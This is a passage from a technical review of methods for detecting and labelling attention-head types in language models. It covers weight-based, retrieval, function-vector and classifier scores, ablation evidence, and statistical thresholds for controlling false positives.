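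The scores also generalized to words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, although the table cannot represent these words directly. In 53 of 64 combinations of model, relation and attention setting, the correlation for these words was no more than 0.05 below that for single-token words.

Both scores in this test rely on the same unembedding matrix and the same $k$. A high correlation therefore means that the embedding is a good stand-in for the vector that the head really receives. It does not show that the head's output matters to the model's answer, and for that Elhelo and Geva used ablation. They set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero, at the last position of the prompt, and measured accuracy on prompts such as "The capital of France is". For comparison they removed the same number of random heads, and they also measured the effect of removing the relation heads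 on control tasks that needed other relations. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Without relation heads | Without random heads | Control tasks, before and after removing relation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
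| Name copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| Adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

Removing the heads for capitals left Pythia 12B completely unable to name capitals but did not lower its accuracy on the control tasks. The heads for comparatives are less specific, since removing them also reduced the model's accuracy on other tasks by almost a third.

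The ablations are better evidence for the ranking of the heads than for the 15% threshold. Only 31 heads in Pythia 12B pass the threshold for capitals, but Elhelo and Geva removed 75, working down the list to heads with much lower scores. The random heads they removed for comparison came from anywhere in the model, while the relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers. Random heads from the same layers would have made a stricter comparison, although the control tasks partly make up for this.

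In the Llama models, the effects were often smaller. Removing 133 heads for a country's language from Llama-3.1 70B lowered accuracy only from 0.96 to 0.90, and removing 154 heads for pronouns had no effect. In Llama-3.1 8B, removing 54 heads slightly raised accuracy at translating English into Spanish, from 0.94 to 0.97. The rest of the model may do the same job, or the model may not use the removed heads for these prompts.

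### How common the relations are

The number of heads that pass the threshold varies widely between relations and models. The counts below exclude suppressive variants, and a dash marks a relation with too few usable pairs.

| Model | Name copying | Country to capital | Year to following year | Adjective to comparative | Word to first letter | Word to homophone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 71 | 60 | 47 | 45 | 4 | 0 |
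| Phi-2 | 25 | 17 | 16 | 47 | 5 | 0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27 | 26 | 14 | 27 | 13 | 0 |
| Pythia 12B | 23 | 31 | 22 | 28 | 13 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3 | 5 | – | 8 | 15 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 14 | 26 | – | 25 | 19 | 2 |

GPT-2 xl has 1,200 heads and Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120, so country-to-capital heads make up 5% of the heads in the first model and 0.5% in the second. The Llama models have fewer such heads even though their larger $k$ makes the test easier to pass. The best head in Llama-3.1 8B scores only 0.49 for capitals, while the best heads in GPT-2 xl, the two Pythia models and Llama-3.1 70B score between 0.87 and 0.98.

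The column for years covers succession, such as going from 1728 to 1729. MAPS finds between 14 and 47 heads that do this in each model tested, whereas Ameisen and Batson describe successor heads as few. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. A head that promotes ten years close to the one it attends to, for as few as 15% of the pairs, would pass MAPS even if it didn't put the next year first.

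Between 20% and 36% of the heads that pass the test for any relation also pass for at least one suppressive variant. In the Llama models, heads that share keys and values often implement the same relation, or one promotes what another suppresses. This makes sense, because such heads extract the same information from a token and differ only in how they write it to the residual stream. Counting them as separate instances of a type overstates how many times the model learned it.

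MAPS found nearly all the heads that earlier work had identified by hand. In GPT-2 small, it correctly classified Wang and colleagues' three name-copying heads and the two heads that lower the probability of names. It missed two of the "backup" heads, which take over when the main ones are removed. In GPT-2 medium, it found the known heads for copying names and recalling capitals.

Elhelo and Geva also reported 25 further heads of these kinds in GPT-2 small and 46 in GPT-2 medium (31 name copiers and 15 heads for capitals). They list 21 of the heads in GPT-2 small as new name copiers, but Wang and colleagues had already identified six of these as backups. For the rest, the weight scores correlated at 0.94 with the heads' outputs when attention was forced onto the name. These heads do seem to copy the names they attend to, and Wang and colleagues may have missed them because they studied only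 one kind of sentence, in which these heads play little part.

Many heads pass the test for relations in more than one category. These make up 38% of the classified heads in GPT-2 xl, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in both Llama-3.1 models (8B and 70B). Elhelo and Geva conclude that smaller models tend to put more relations on a single head, and they treat Llama-3.1 8B as an exception that its shared keys and values might explain. But the share differs only between model families, which also differ in their tokenizers, their training data and the relations tested, so size may not be the cause.

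The Llama 3.1 models date from 2024, and there seems to be no published replication of MAPS on models from 2025 or 2026. It is unknown whether newer models also have the lower counts found in Llama.

### What the weights leave out

A table of tokens shows the effect of attending to a word but not how often the head attends to it. Head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small has a weight score of 0.88 for name copying. Its output scores only 0.23 on the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 0.92 on a prompt of names copied one after another. Both results are compatible with the weights, so a survey that used only the weights would list the head as a strong name copier and would not show that it often does something else. The QK table could help, but it covers only the part of attention that depends on which two tokens are involved, and MAPS does not use it.

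The scores also don't reflect how strongly a head writes. Multiplying an OV matrix by 0.01 leaves the order of the tokens in every row unchanged, so a head whose output is too weak to affect the prediction can have a perfect score. Ameisen and Batson mention this as one reason a successor head might score well but contribute nothing. They add that a head may influence the prediction mostly through later layers, which the table leaves out.

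MAPS drops the bias terms, which are fixed vectors that some models add inside a head. Since attention weights sum to 1, the bias on the values adds the same vector whatever the head attends to. That vector cannot be why a head promotes Paris for France and Cairo for Egypt, but it can move a token into or out of the top ten.

Scoring pairs of tokens can't detect functions that depend on position, because a pair of tokens has no position. A previous-token head, for example, may pass on any kind of information. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compared heads that share this behaviour and found that their OV circuits read from and write to parts of the residual stream that hardly overlap, so a detector has no single OV signature to look for. Idioms and other units longer than a token are a problem for the same reason.

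Scoring heads from their weights misses the most in early layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that multiplying an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix assumes that the vector is already in the same space as the output vocabulary. Early heads often write information for later layers to use, such as the fact that "cat" came before "sat", and this information need not resemble any token. A low score in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the head does nothing interesting.

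*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* avoids the vocabulary by comparing the weights of heads with each other. This can reveal that two heads have similar weights, but it does not name their function. To label the heads of BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, the paper used scores for types such as induction, along with labels from earlier work.

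## Scoring heads by what they contribute to a task

Some surveys start from a task, such as finding a fact in a long document, and score each head by what it does while the model performs that task. They do this because neither attention patterns nor weights show whether a model relies on a head for anything useful. The task is then part of the head type's definition, so changing the task can change which heads qualify.

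### The retrieval score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy information out of long texts. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. As the model writes each token of its answer, a head copies that token if the position it attends to most lies inside the needle and holds the same token. The retrieval score of head $h$ is

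$$R_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that the head copied. Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", with one token per word. A head that attends most to "sandwich", "Dolores" and "Park" as the model writes those words, but attends elsewhere for the other three, scores 0.5.

Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, combining three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and 10 needle positions. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. In models from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5), about 3% to 6% of heads passed, while roughly 45% to 73% scored zero. Masking the top 50 heads, or about 5% of the total, brought every model's result on the needle test below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads lowered it much less.

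The score has two weaknesses as a detector. It counts only the position with the most attention, so a head with 51% of its attention on the first token and 49% on the right word scores zero. It also does not distinguish retrieval heads from induction heads. Once the model has written "Dolores", an induction head attends to "Park", the word that followed "Dolores" in the needle, and so passes the copying test.

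Wu and colleagues also correlated head scores across models. The correlation exceeded 0.8 between a base model and its fine-tuned versions but was below 0.1 between model families, which they attribute to differences in pretraining. However, the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so two separately trained models could have very similar heads and still show little correlation.

### Revised scores for retrieval

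Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, object that the copying test misses heads that find relevant text without repeating it word for word. They instead measure the attention that the question gives to the relevant document:

$$Q_h = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in d^*} A_{ij}$$

Here $q$ is the set of question tokens and $d^*$ is the set of tokens in the document that holds the answer. Computing the score doesn't require the model to generate text, but the correct document must already be labeled. For vision-language models, *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses a similar score and subtracts the attention that the same evidence receives when the question is uninformative.

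Using 70 questions about long chat histories, Zhang and colleagues ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by this score. Only 8 of their top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by copying score, although the two top-64 lists shared 32. By chance, the top-32 lists would share about one head and the top-64 lists about four, so the two scores are related but select substantially different heads. Masking the top 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 copying heads did much less harm, even though the copying score is defined using that test.

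In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same copying test to each generated token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 13 heads copied at each token, and the set changed from one token to the next. They compared these sets with a fixed list of the 20 heads that copy most often, using the Jaccard index (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either). The index averaged 0.35 and fell to 0.12 when they extended the list to 100 heads. They conclude that even a longer list leaves out most of the active heads.

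However, a fixed list seems able to cover retrieval in this model on the needle test, though it needs to include more than 20 heads. If 13 heads are active and all of them are on a list of 100, the index is only 0.13, so a value of 0.12 means the list contains nearly all of them. By the same arithmetic, the list of 20 contains eight or nine of the 13.

Lin and colleagues also masked the heads active at each token, which damaged retrieval far more than masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list. This comparison favours the per-token set, because they chose it after seeing which heads attended to the right token.

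### Function-vector heads

The copying test and the query-focused score both measure attention, with masking as a separate check. The score for function-vector heads directly measures a causal effect. These heads carry a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. Performing a task from such examples is called few-shot in-context learning.

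Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, scored heads with a method from earlier work:

1. Run the model on correct prompts for a task, such as "hot: cold, big: small, tall:", and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt twice, once unchanged and once with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1.
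4. Measure how much the replacement raises the probability of the correct answer, here "short".

In symbols, the score of head $a$ on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ with correct answer $y$ is

$$S_{FV}(a \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $\bar a^{\,t}$ is the head's average output on correct prompts for task $t$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. If the replacement raises the probability of "short" from 0.05 to 0.15, the head scores 0.10 on that prompt.

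Yin and Steinhardt surveyed 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared the top 2% of heads by function-vector score with the top 2% by prefix matching on repeated random tokens. The two lists shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. In the smallest model, each list contains only one head, so the lack of overlap there means little. The two scores are still correlated. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

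This correlation can mislead an ablation study. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. In models above a billion parameters, this difference disappeared when they spared any induction head that was also in the top 2% for function vectors. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when they spared the top induction heads. They conclude that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads.

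The test gives function-vector heads an advantage because Yin and Steinhardt chose those heads for their effect on few-shot prompts, but chose induction heads by their attention to random tokens. Scoring on 26 tasks and testing on 19 different ones reduces this advantage but does not remove it.

The result also depends on the measure of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had used the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. On that measure, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

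The label can also depend on when in training the survey is done. In the Pythia models, many eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism, but they also consider that these heads may perform several functions and attend less consistently to induction targets as they acquire new ones.

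### Cognitive Mirrors: eight reasoning functions

Replacing the output of one head at a time takes almost 3.8 million runs for a model with 1,024 heads, given 37 tasks and 100 prompts per task. A classifier that takes all the heads as input together avoids these runs. *Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used one to assign heads to eight functions: retrieval, knowledge recall, semantic understanding, syntactic understanding, mathematical calculation, inference, logical reasoning and decision-making.

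They had GPT-4o split questions from five reasoning datasets into smaller steps and label each step with one function. Human annotators then checked the steps and corrected the labels. The resulting dataset, CogQA, has 570 questions and 3,402 subquestions. As a model answered each subquestion, Ma and colleagues recorded the output of every head, averaged over up to five important words of the answer. They trained the classifier to predict the function from these outputs, and it was right 75% to 85% of the time in six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5 families. The importance of head $h$ for function $c$ is

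$$I_h^{(c)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \hat y_c}{\partial x_h} \cdot x_h\right]$$

where $x_h$ is the head's recorded output and $\hat y_c$ is the classifier's score for the function. This estimates how much the head contributes to the classifier's decision, which is not the same as its contribution to the model's answer. A head could reveal that the model is doing arithmetic without helping with the arithmetic.

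For each function, Ma and colleagues sorted the heads by importance and kept those before the point where the curve flattens out. Between 5.2% and 19.5% of heads passed for each function, though they describe the result as sparse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 heads, and the lists for the eight functions have 828 entries in total, so either many heads are on several lists or most heads have a label.

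They then masked the selected heads and measured accuracy as the share of answers that stayed similar to the model's original answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

| Model | Heads masked | Retrieval answers unchanged | Recall answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 85% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Retrieval | 8% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recall | 75% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75% | 54% |
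| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71% | 30% |

In Qwen3-8B, each set of heads mainly affects the function it is labelled with. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the retrieval heads changed slightly more recall answers than masking the recall heads did, so the labels are less specific than they seem. On COMET, a graded measure of similarity, however, the recall heads had the larger effect on recall. In Llama-3.2-3B, masking the mathematics heads left 80% of mathematics answers unchanged, while masking random heads left 70% unchanged.

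Ma and colleagues report no significance tests, and some of the test sets seem to be very small. The percentages for decision-making, for example, are consistent with a set of only 22 questions. The evidence is strongest for retrieval, where masking the selected heads had a large effect in all six models.

### Using gradients to choose which heads to test

In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) used gradients to choose which heads to test directly. They studied words whose translation depends on context. The English "it", for example, can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the noun it refers to. A model passes an example if it gives the correct translation a higher probability than versions with the wrong word.

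The direct test forces a head to put 99% of its attention on a chosen link, such as the one from the pronoun to its noun, and measures the change in accuracy. EuroLLM 9B has 1,344 heads. With ten possible links, that means 13,440 evaluations of the whole dataset. Maka and colleagues instead calculate a loss for each example,

$$L = \max\left(0,\; \mu - P(\text{correct}) + \max_i P(\text{wrong}_i)\right)$$

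and use backpropagation to find how a small increase in each attention weight would change it. They set the margin $\mu$ to 0, so only examples that the model gets wrong contribute. They then average the results over the dataset, rank every pair of head and link, and run the direct test on the top 3%.

For EuroLLM 9B on one German dataset, this takes 175 GPU hours, compared with an estimated 5,824 for testing every pair. The saving was at least 96% in the reported cases. The ranking is only moderately accurate at finding pairs that significantly improve accuracy, with an average precision of 0.45 to 0.68 (1 is perfect), but it works as a shortlist because most of the useful pairs are near the top. Gradients on single examples can change sign as the attention increases, but averaging over the dataset reduces this problem.

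The "50 phenomena" in the paper's abstract are 50 combinations of model, language and phenomenon. The study covers four models, translation from English into four languages, and four phenomena: gender, formality, omitted verbs and noun inflection. The accuracy changes for formality and inflection, which make up 18 of the 50 combinations, were not statistically significant.

Maka and colleagues found that some heads improved accuracy when made to attend to different links, in some cases across languages and phenomena, and they call these heads general-purpose. Other heads already gave a link a lot of attention, but changing that attention made no significant difference. For two such heads in EuroLLM 1.7B, even reducing that attention to 1% did not significantly lower accuracy, perhaps because other heads serve the same function. An attention-pattern detector would flag these heads although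 the model can do without them. The gradient ranking can instead overlook a head that already contributes fully, because it favours heads that would help if they attended more.

### One label, different sets of heads

Three of these studies looked for retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and selected very different numbers.

| Source | Which heads count | Number of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Copied at least one needle token | 238 |
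| Ma and colleagues | Most important for classifying retrieval steps | 118 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Highest attention from question to document | 16 |

The cutoffs explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues chose to use 16 heads, while Lin and colleagues counted every head that copied even once. The tasks also differ. A typical retrieval step in CogQA is to find the normal price of a newspaper subscription in a two-sentence problem. A head that helps with this doesn't have to be able to find a sentence among 50,000 tokens.

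Even small changes to the scoring procedure can change how heads rank. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) uses a version of the copying score that needs only one run of the model. In OLMo, its ranking of heads had a correlation of only 0.54 with the ranking from a stricter copying score. Masking the heads chosen by the single-run score still destroyed the model's ability to recall the needle, so passing an ablation test does not show that a list of heads is complete or that no other list would pass.

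A head's score may also depend on the language of the benchmark. Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, masked 384 heads of Aya-23 8B one at a time and found some that affected answers only in English and others only in Hindi. The study used 500 questions per language and did not estimate chance variation, so some of these differences could be noise.

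## Setting thresholds and estimating false positives

Every detector flags some heads by mistake, and these mistakes matter most when the head type is rare. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, of which 20 are induction heads. A detector that finds 90% of the induction heads and wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag 18 induction heads and about 20 other heads. More than half of the heads it flags are false positives, even though it classifies about 98% of the model's heads correctly.

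Precision is the share of flagged heads that really belong to the type. If a share $\pi$ of all heads belongs to the type, and the detector flags a share $r$ of these and a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The same detector gives very different results depending on how common the type is:

| True heads among 1,024 | Found | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
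|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 20 | 18% |
| 20 | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| 200 | 180 | 16 | 92% |

First-token heads make up more than half of the heads in some models, so a loose threshold for detecting them does little harm to precision. Suppose instead that a detector is looking for induction heads, and a model has 20 of them among its 1,024 heads. Even if the detector finds all 20, it can mislabel at most two of the other 1,004 heads and still reach 90% precision, which is a false positive rate of 0.2%.

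### Many tests, many chances to pass

MAPS gives each head up to 40 scores, one for each of 20 relations and one for each relation's suppressive variant. Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120 heads but too few usable word pairs for one relation, so each head gets 38 scores, for a total of 194,560. If heads without the relevant function passed one test in a thousand, about 195 passes would be false. Elhelo and Geva's counts for this model add up to only 326 passes, so even this low error rate would make more than half of them false.

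The usual remedy starts from a p-value, which is the probability that a head without the function would score at least as high as the head in question. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a statistics text, compares two ways of handling many p-values at once. Holm's procedure limits the probability of even one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among everything flagged. For $m$ tests and a target rate $q$, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $r$ for which

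$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{r}{m}\,q$$

and flags the top $r$.

If five heads have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.6, four are below 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg with $q = 0.05$ compares the five p-values with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and flags three heads. Holm's procedure, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on until one fails, flags two.

*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) recommends controlling the false discovery rate when screening for candidates and using the stricter standard for a final claim. By the same reasoning, a survey that lists candidate heads for further study can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but a paper that claims a function for a particular head should use Holm's.

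Researchers often get p-values by repeating the measurement on shuffled or random data. With $K$ repetitions, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random scores at least as high as the real one}}{K+1}$$

With $K$ repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(K+1)$. For 20 heads out of 1,024 to pass Benjamini–Hochberg at a 5% false discovery rate, all 20 need p-values below about 0.001, which takes at least 1,023 repetitions.

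The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure's guarantee on the false discovery rate (FDR) holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) proves that it can fail for correlated two-sided tests. Scores from heads tested on the same texts are correlated. However, detectors usually use one-sided tests, which check only whether a score is unusually high, so this proof does not apply to them. Running the whole survey on random data and counting the heads that pass is still worthwhile.

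A researcher who tries several scores and cut-offs before reporting one is also running extra tests. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) looked at 192 heads in Gemma 4 31B and found that four heads chosen by ablation all ranked in the top 38 for copying text. The probability of this happening by chance is 0.0013. After correcting for the choice among three scores and three cut-offs, it rises to 0.0133, which is still below the usual 0.05 threshold.

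### Fixed scores and fixed percentages

The simplest threshold is a round number. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) classes a head in Pythia as a first-token specialist if it puts, on average, more than 0.10 of its attention on the first token. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token 0.10 at the tenth position and 0.01 at the hundredth, so it can pass this threshold on very short texts but falls well below it on long ones.

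A fixed threshold is also hard to apply to another kind of model. The same paper classifies heads in Mamba-2, a model without attention, using a different quantity with its own threshold. It finds that 27–35% of Mamba-2's heads meet the threshold for exactly two classes, compared with 2–12% in Pythia. Some of this gap could be due to the choice of thresholds.

Dividing a head's score by the score that even attention would give makes scores more comparable. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) did this for BERT in *The heads hypothesis*, using a measure much like selectivity. They divided a head's average attention to the tokens that heads of a given type are expected to attend to by its average attention to all tokens. If a sentence has 20 tokens and a head puts 0.3 of its attention on two of those expected tokens, the score is $(0.3/2)/(1/20) = 3$.

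Pande and colleagues test whether a head's mean score across sentences reliably exceeds a threshold, using a one-tailed test at the 0.05 level. The test helps because a few sentences with extreme scores can raise a head's average. One head in their study averages above 3 but fails the test for a mean above 3. With enough sentences, however, a head with a true mean of 3.01 would pass. The test protects against noise, but the researcher still has to decide whether 3 is high enough, and Pande and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is subjective.

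Flagging a fixed percentage of heads avoids the need to choose a threshold score. Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's induction score over 1,000 random sequences, so sampling noise should barely affect the ranking of heads. But they flag the top 2%, which is 20 heads in a model with 1,024, whether the model has five induction heads or 60.

### Thresholds from chance

A threshold can also come from the scores that heads would get by chance, and the answer depends on what "chance" means.

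*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* simulated heads with random attention, treating every way of dividing attention among the earlier tokens as equally likely. For context lengths of 4, 8 and 16 tokens, a prefix-matching score had to reach 0.72, 0.35 and 0.16 respectively to beat 99% of the simulated heads. The trained models with these context lengths scored below the thresholds, so their seemingly high scores were not evidence of induction.

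This test becomes too easy to pass on longer texts. For 50 random tokens written twice, the same calculation gives a threshold of roughly 0.02, so a head that puts 3% of its attention on the right target would pass, although hardly anyone would call it an induction head.

Elhelo and Geva checked their 15% threshold against a baseline of random matrices, and the results imply a false discovery rate of about 2% in GPT-2 xl. This estimate doesn't count trained heads that pass for the wrong reason, such as a head that promotes the same capitals for every country.

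Measuring the trained head's attention to random positions avoids this problem, and those scores can serve as a noise floor. But a random position may differ from an induction target in other ways, such as its distance from the current token. A closer control would replace the earlier copy of the current token with an unrelated token and measure attention to the same position as before. This removes the repetition while keeping the distance the same.

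### Annotated heads and precision-recall curves

If earlier work has labelled some heads, a researcher can gradually lower the threshold and record precision and recall (the share of labelled heads found) at each value. The area under the precision-recall curve, PR-AUC, summarises how well the score ranks the heads. A perfect ranking has a PR-AUC of 1, and a random ranking has one roughly equal to the share of heads that are labelled.

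Each of a head's weight matrices reads from or writes to only part of the residual stream. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* measures how much two such parts overlap, on a scale from 0 to 64 in GPT-2 small. The paper ranked 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head by overlap and checked whether the top pairs contained heads with known roles in the Mary and John task. It counted 36 of the model's 144 heads as positives, so a random ranking would score about 0.25.

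| Earlier head's output compared with later head's | Projection Kernel | Composition Score (older measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Query weights | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Key weights | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Value weights | 0.289 | 0.215 |
| Average | 0.395 | 0.265 |

The Projection Kernel is clearly better than the older measure, which on average barely beats chance. It also averaged higher in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190). Still, an average of 0.395 is too low to label heads automatically.

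The choice of summary metric matters a great deal for rare types. A second test in the paper checked whether heads of the same type overlap more than other pairs. The Projection Kernel's average ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a true pair ranks above a false one, was 0.809, but its PR-AUC was only 0.047. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, of which only 15 are pairs of induction heads. With an ROC-AUC of 0.809, nearly 2,000 false pairs would rank above a typical true one. A survey of a rare type should therefore report PR-AUC, along with the score of a random ranking.

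This method depends on the quality of the labels. Wang and colleagues labelled heads for one kind of sentence, so a head that counts as a false positive here may do the job being tested for on other text. *Measuring Affinity* also revised the labels, replacing one of the three duplicate-token heads with another that scored higher in its own replication and adding previous-token and induction heads from its own top-ten lists.

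The paper also derives the overlap expected between random subspaces. For GPT-2 small, the formula gives a mean of 5.33 and a standard deviation of 0.11. Even the type of weight pairing closest to this random distribution has a noticeably different spread, and the paper warns against relying on significance tests that use the random distribution as a baseline.

### Xu's selectivity screen

Xu's preprint combines several of these methods. It scores every head for six attention patterns. Its selectivity threshold is 30 for labeling a head, 50 for including it in the induction circuit (the group of heads that together carry out induction), and 100 for including it in the previous-token circuit.

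It is not entirely clear how much attention these thresholds require, because some of the scores are higher than the stated formula allows. In an experiment on a smaller model, Xu divides by the head's own average attention to other positions, which would explain the high scores. If the main screen does the same, a selectivity of 50 corresponds to 16% of the head's attention.

Xu treats a head's label separately from its circuit membership because each head gets only one label. In the three models with about a billion active parameters, between 54% and 78% of heads get the label "first-token", and some of these also perform induction. One head in the smaller Pythia 410M has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction. Removing it alone halved the model's accuracy on induction, so a survey that counted only the main label would have missed a head that is important for induction.

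The threshold of 50 comes from an ablation test on Pythia 410M. The test uses 2,000 synthetic texts in which a random token A is followed by B, and A appears again at the end. The model is correct if its top prediction is B. Before any heads were removed, it got 74 texts right (3.7%). Removing the 8 heads with a selectivity of at least 100 left two correct answers, and removing the 11 heads above 50 left none, so the preference for 50 over 100 rests on a difference of two answers.

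Xu applied this threshold to three other models and later checked it on each. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 2,000, converted from the reported percentages, with the number of removed heads in brackets where the preprint gives it.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 20 | 96 |
| Selectivity ≥ 100 | – | 1 (2 heads) | about 1 (3 heads) |
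| Selectivity ≥ 50 | 5 (3 heads) | 1 (3 heads) | 0 (4 heads) |
| Selectivity ≥ 30 | 1 (6 heads) | 1 | 0 (4 heads) |
| Selectivity ≥ 10 | 0 (11 heads) | 1 | 0 |

Xu concludes that 50 is slightly too strict for Pythia 1B, conservative for OLMo 1B and exactly right for OLMoE. The sweep supports a small circuit in each model, since removing two to four heads eliminates nearly all correct answers. It is much weaker evidence for a particular threshold, because the three models got at most 96 answers right to begin with, and once almost none remain, removing more heads can't make a visible difference. In OLMo 1B, the third head above 50 might be a false positive, or it might be a true induction head that was removed when almost no correct answers were left to lose.

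For the noise floor, Xu measured selectivity for 500 random target positions per model and took the 99th percentile. This lets through far more heads than a threshold of 50:

| Model | Total heads | Above noise floor | Selectivity ≥ 50 | Expected above the floor by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 33 | 3 | 1.3 |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 12 | 3 | 2.6 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 70 | 4 | 2.6 |

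The last column is 1% of the heads. By this estimate, chance accounts for about 4% of the heads above the floor in Pythia 1B and OLMoE, but 21% in OLMo 1B. Most of the others probably really do attend selectively to the induction target, though perhaps only very slightly. The noise floor is below a selectivity of 2 in every model, and on these texts a selectivity of 2 means that less than 1% of a head's attention goes to the target. Xu sensibly recommends a threshold of 2 only for choosing heads to study further.

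Labels can also depend on where in the text they are measured. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, Xu labelled heads at the last position of the text, then repeated the test at five positions. Of 23 heads labelled as attending to the current or previous token, 18 kept their label at all five. Most changes were from one of these two types to the other. The check excluded the five induction heads, whose target exists only at particular positions. In a separate test, those five heads stayed above a selectivity of 50 after further training on a different collection of web text.

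### How fragile a random control can be

To show that a circuit matters, researchers compare the effect of removing it with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers. Xu originally ran this control once per model. In the control for the wider set of Pythia 1B heads, those with a selectivity of at least 10, removing random heads raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight further random draws averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu looked for a mechanism behind the large increase and found none. The eight draws varied less in the other two models, from 0.75% to 1.95% in OLMo 1B and from 3.85% to 15.60% in OLMoE.

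Xu recommends at least five draws when a control's effect is large or surprising, and considers one enough when the effect is small. But a researcher with a single draw can't tell whether it is typical. In Pythia 1B, a single result of 4% would have looked reassuring and hidden the very wide spread between draws. Even nine draws are too few for a significance test at the 0.05 level, which needs at least 19. If removing the circuit does more damage than all nine, the p-value is still 1/10.

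The controls for the main circuits, at the threshold of 50, still use a single draw. In OLMoE, removing the circuit lowered accuracy from 4.80% to zero, but removing random heads from the same layers lowered it to 1.30%. Xu suggests those layers contain many other heads involved in induction. The control figures for the previous-token circuits are identical to those for the induction circuits, although the previous-token circuits have two to three times as many heads. Xu therefore seems to have reused the controls, which would not match the previous-token circuits in size.

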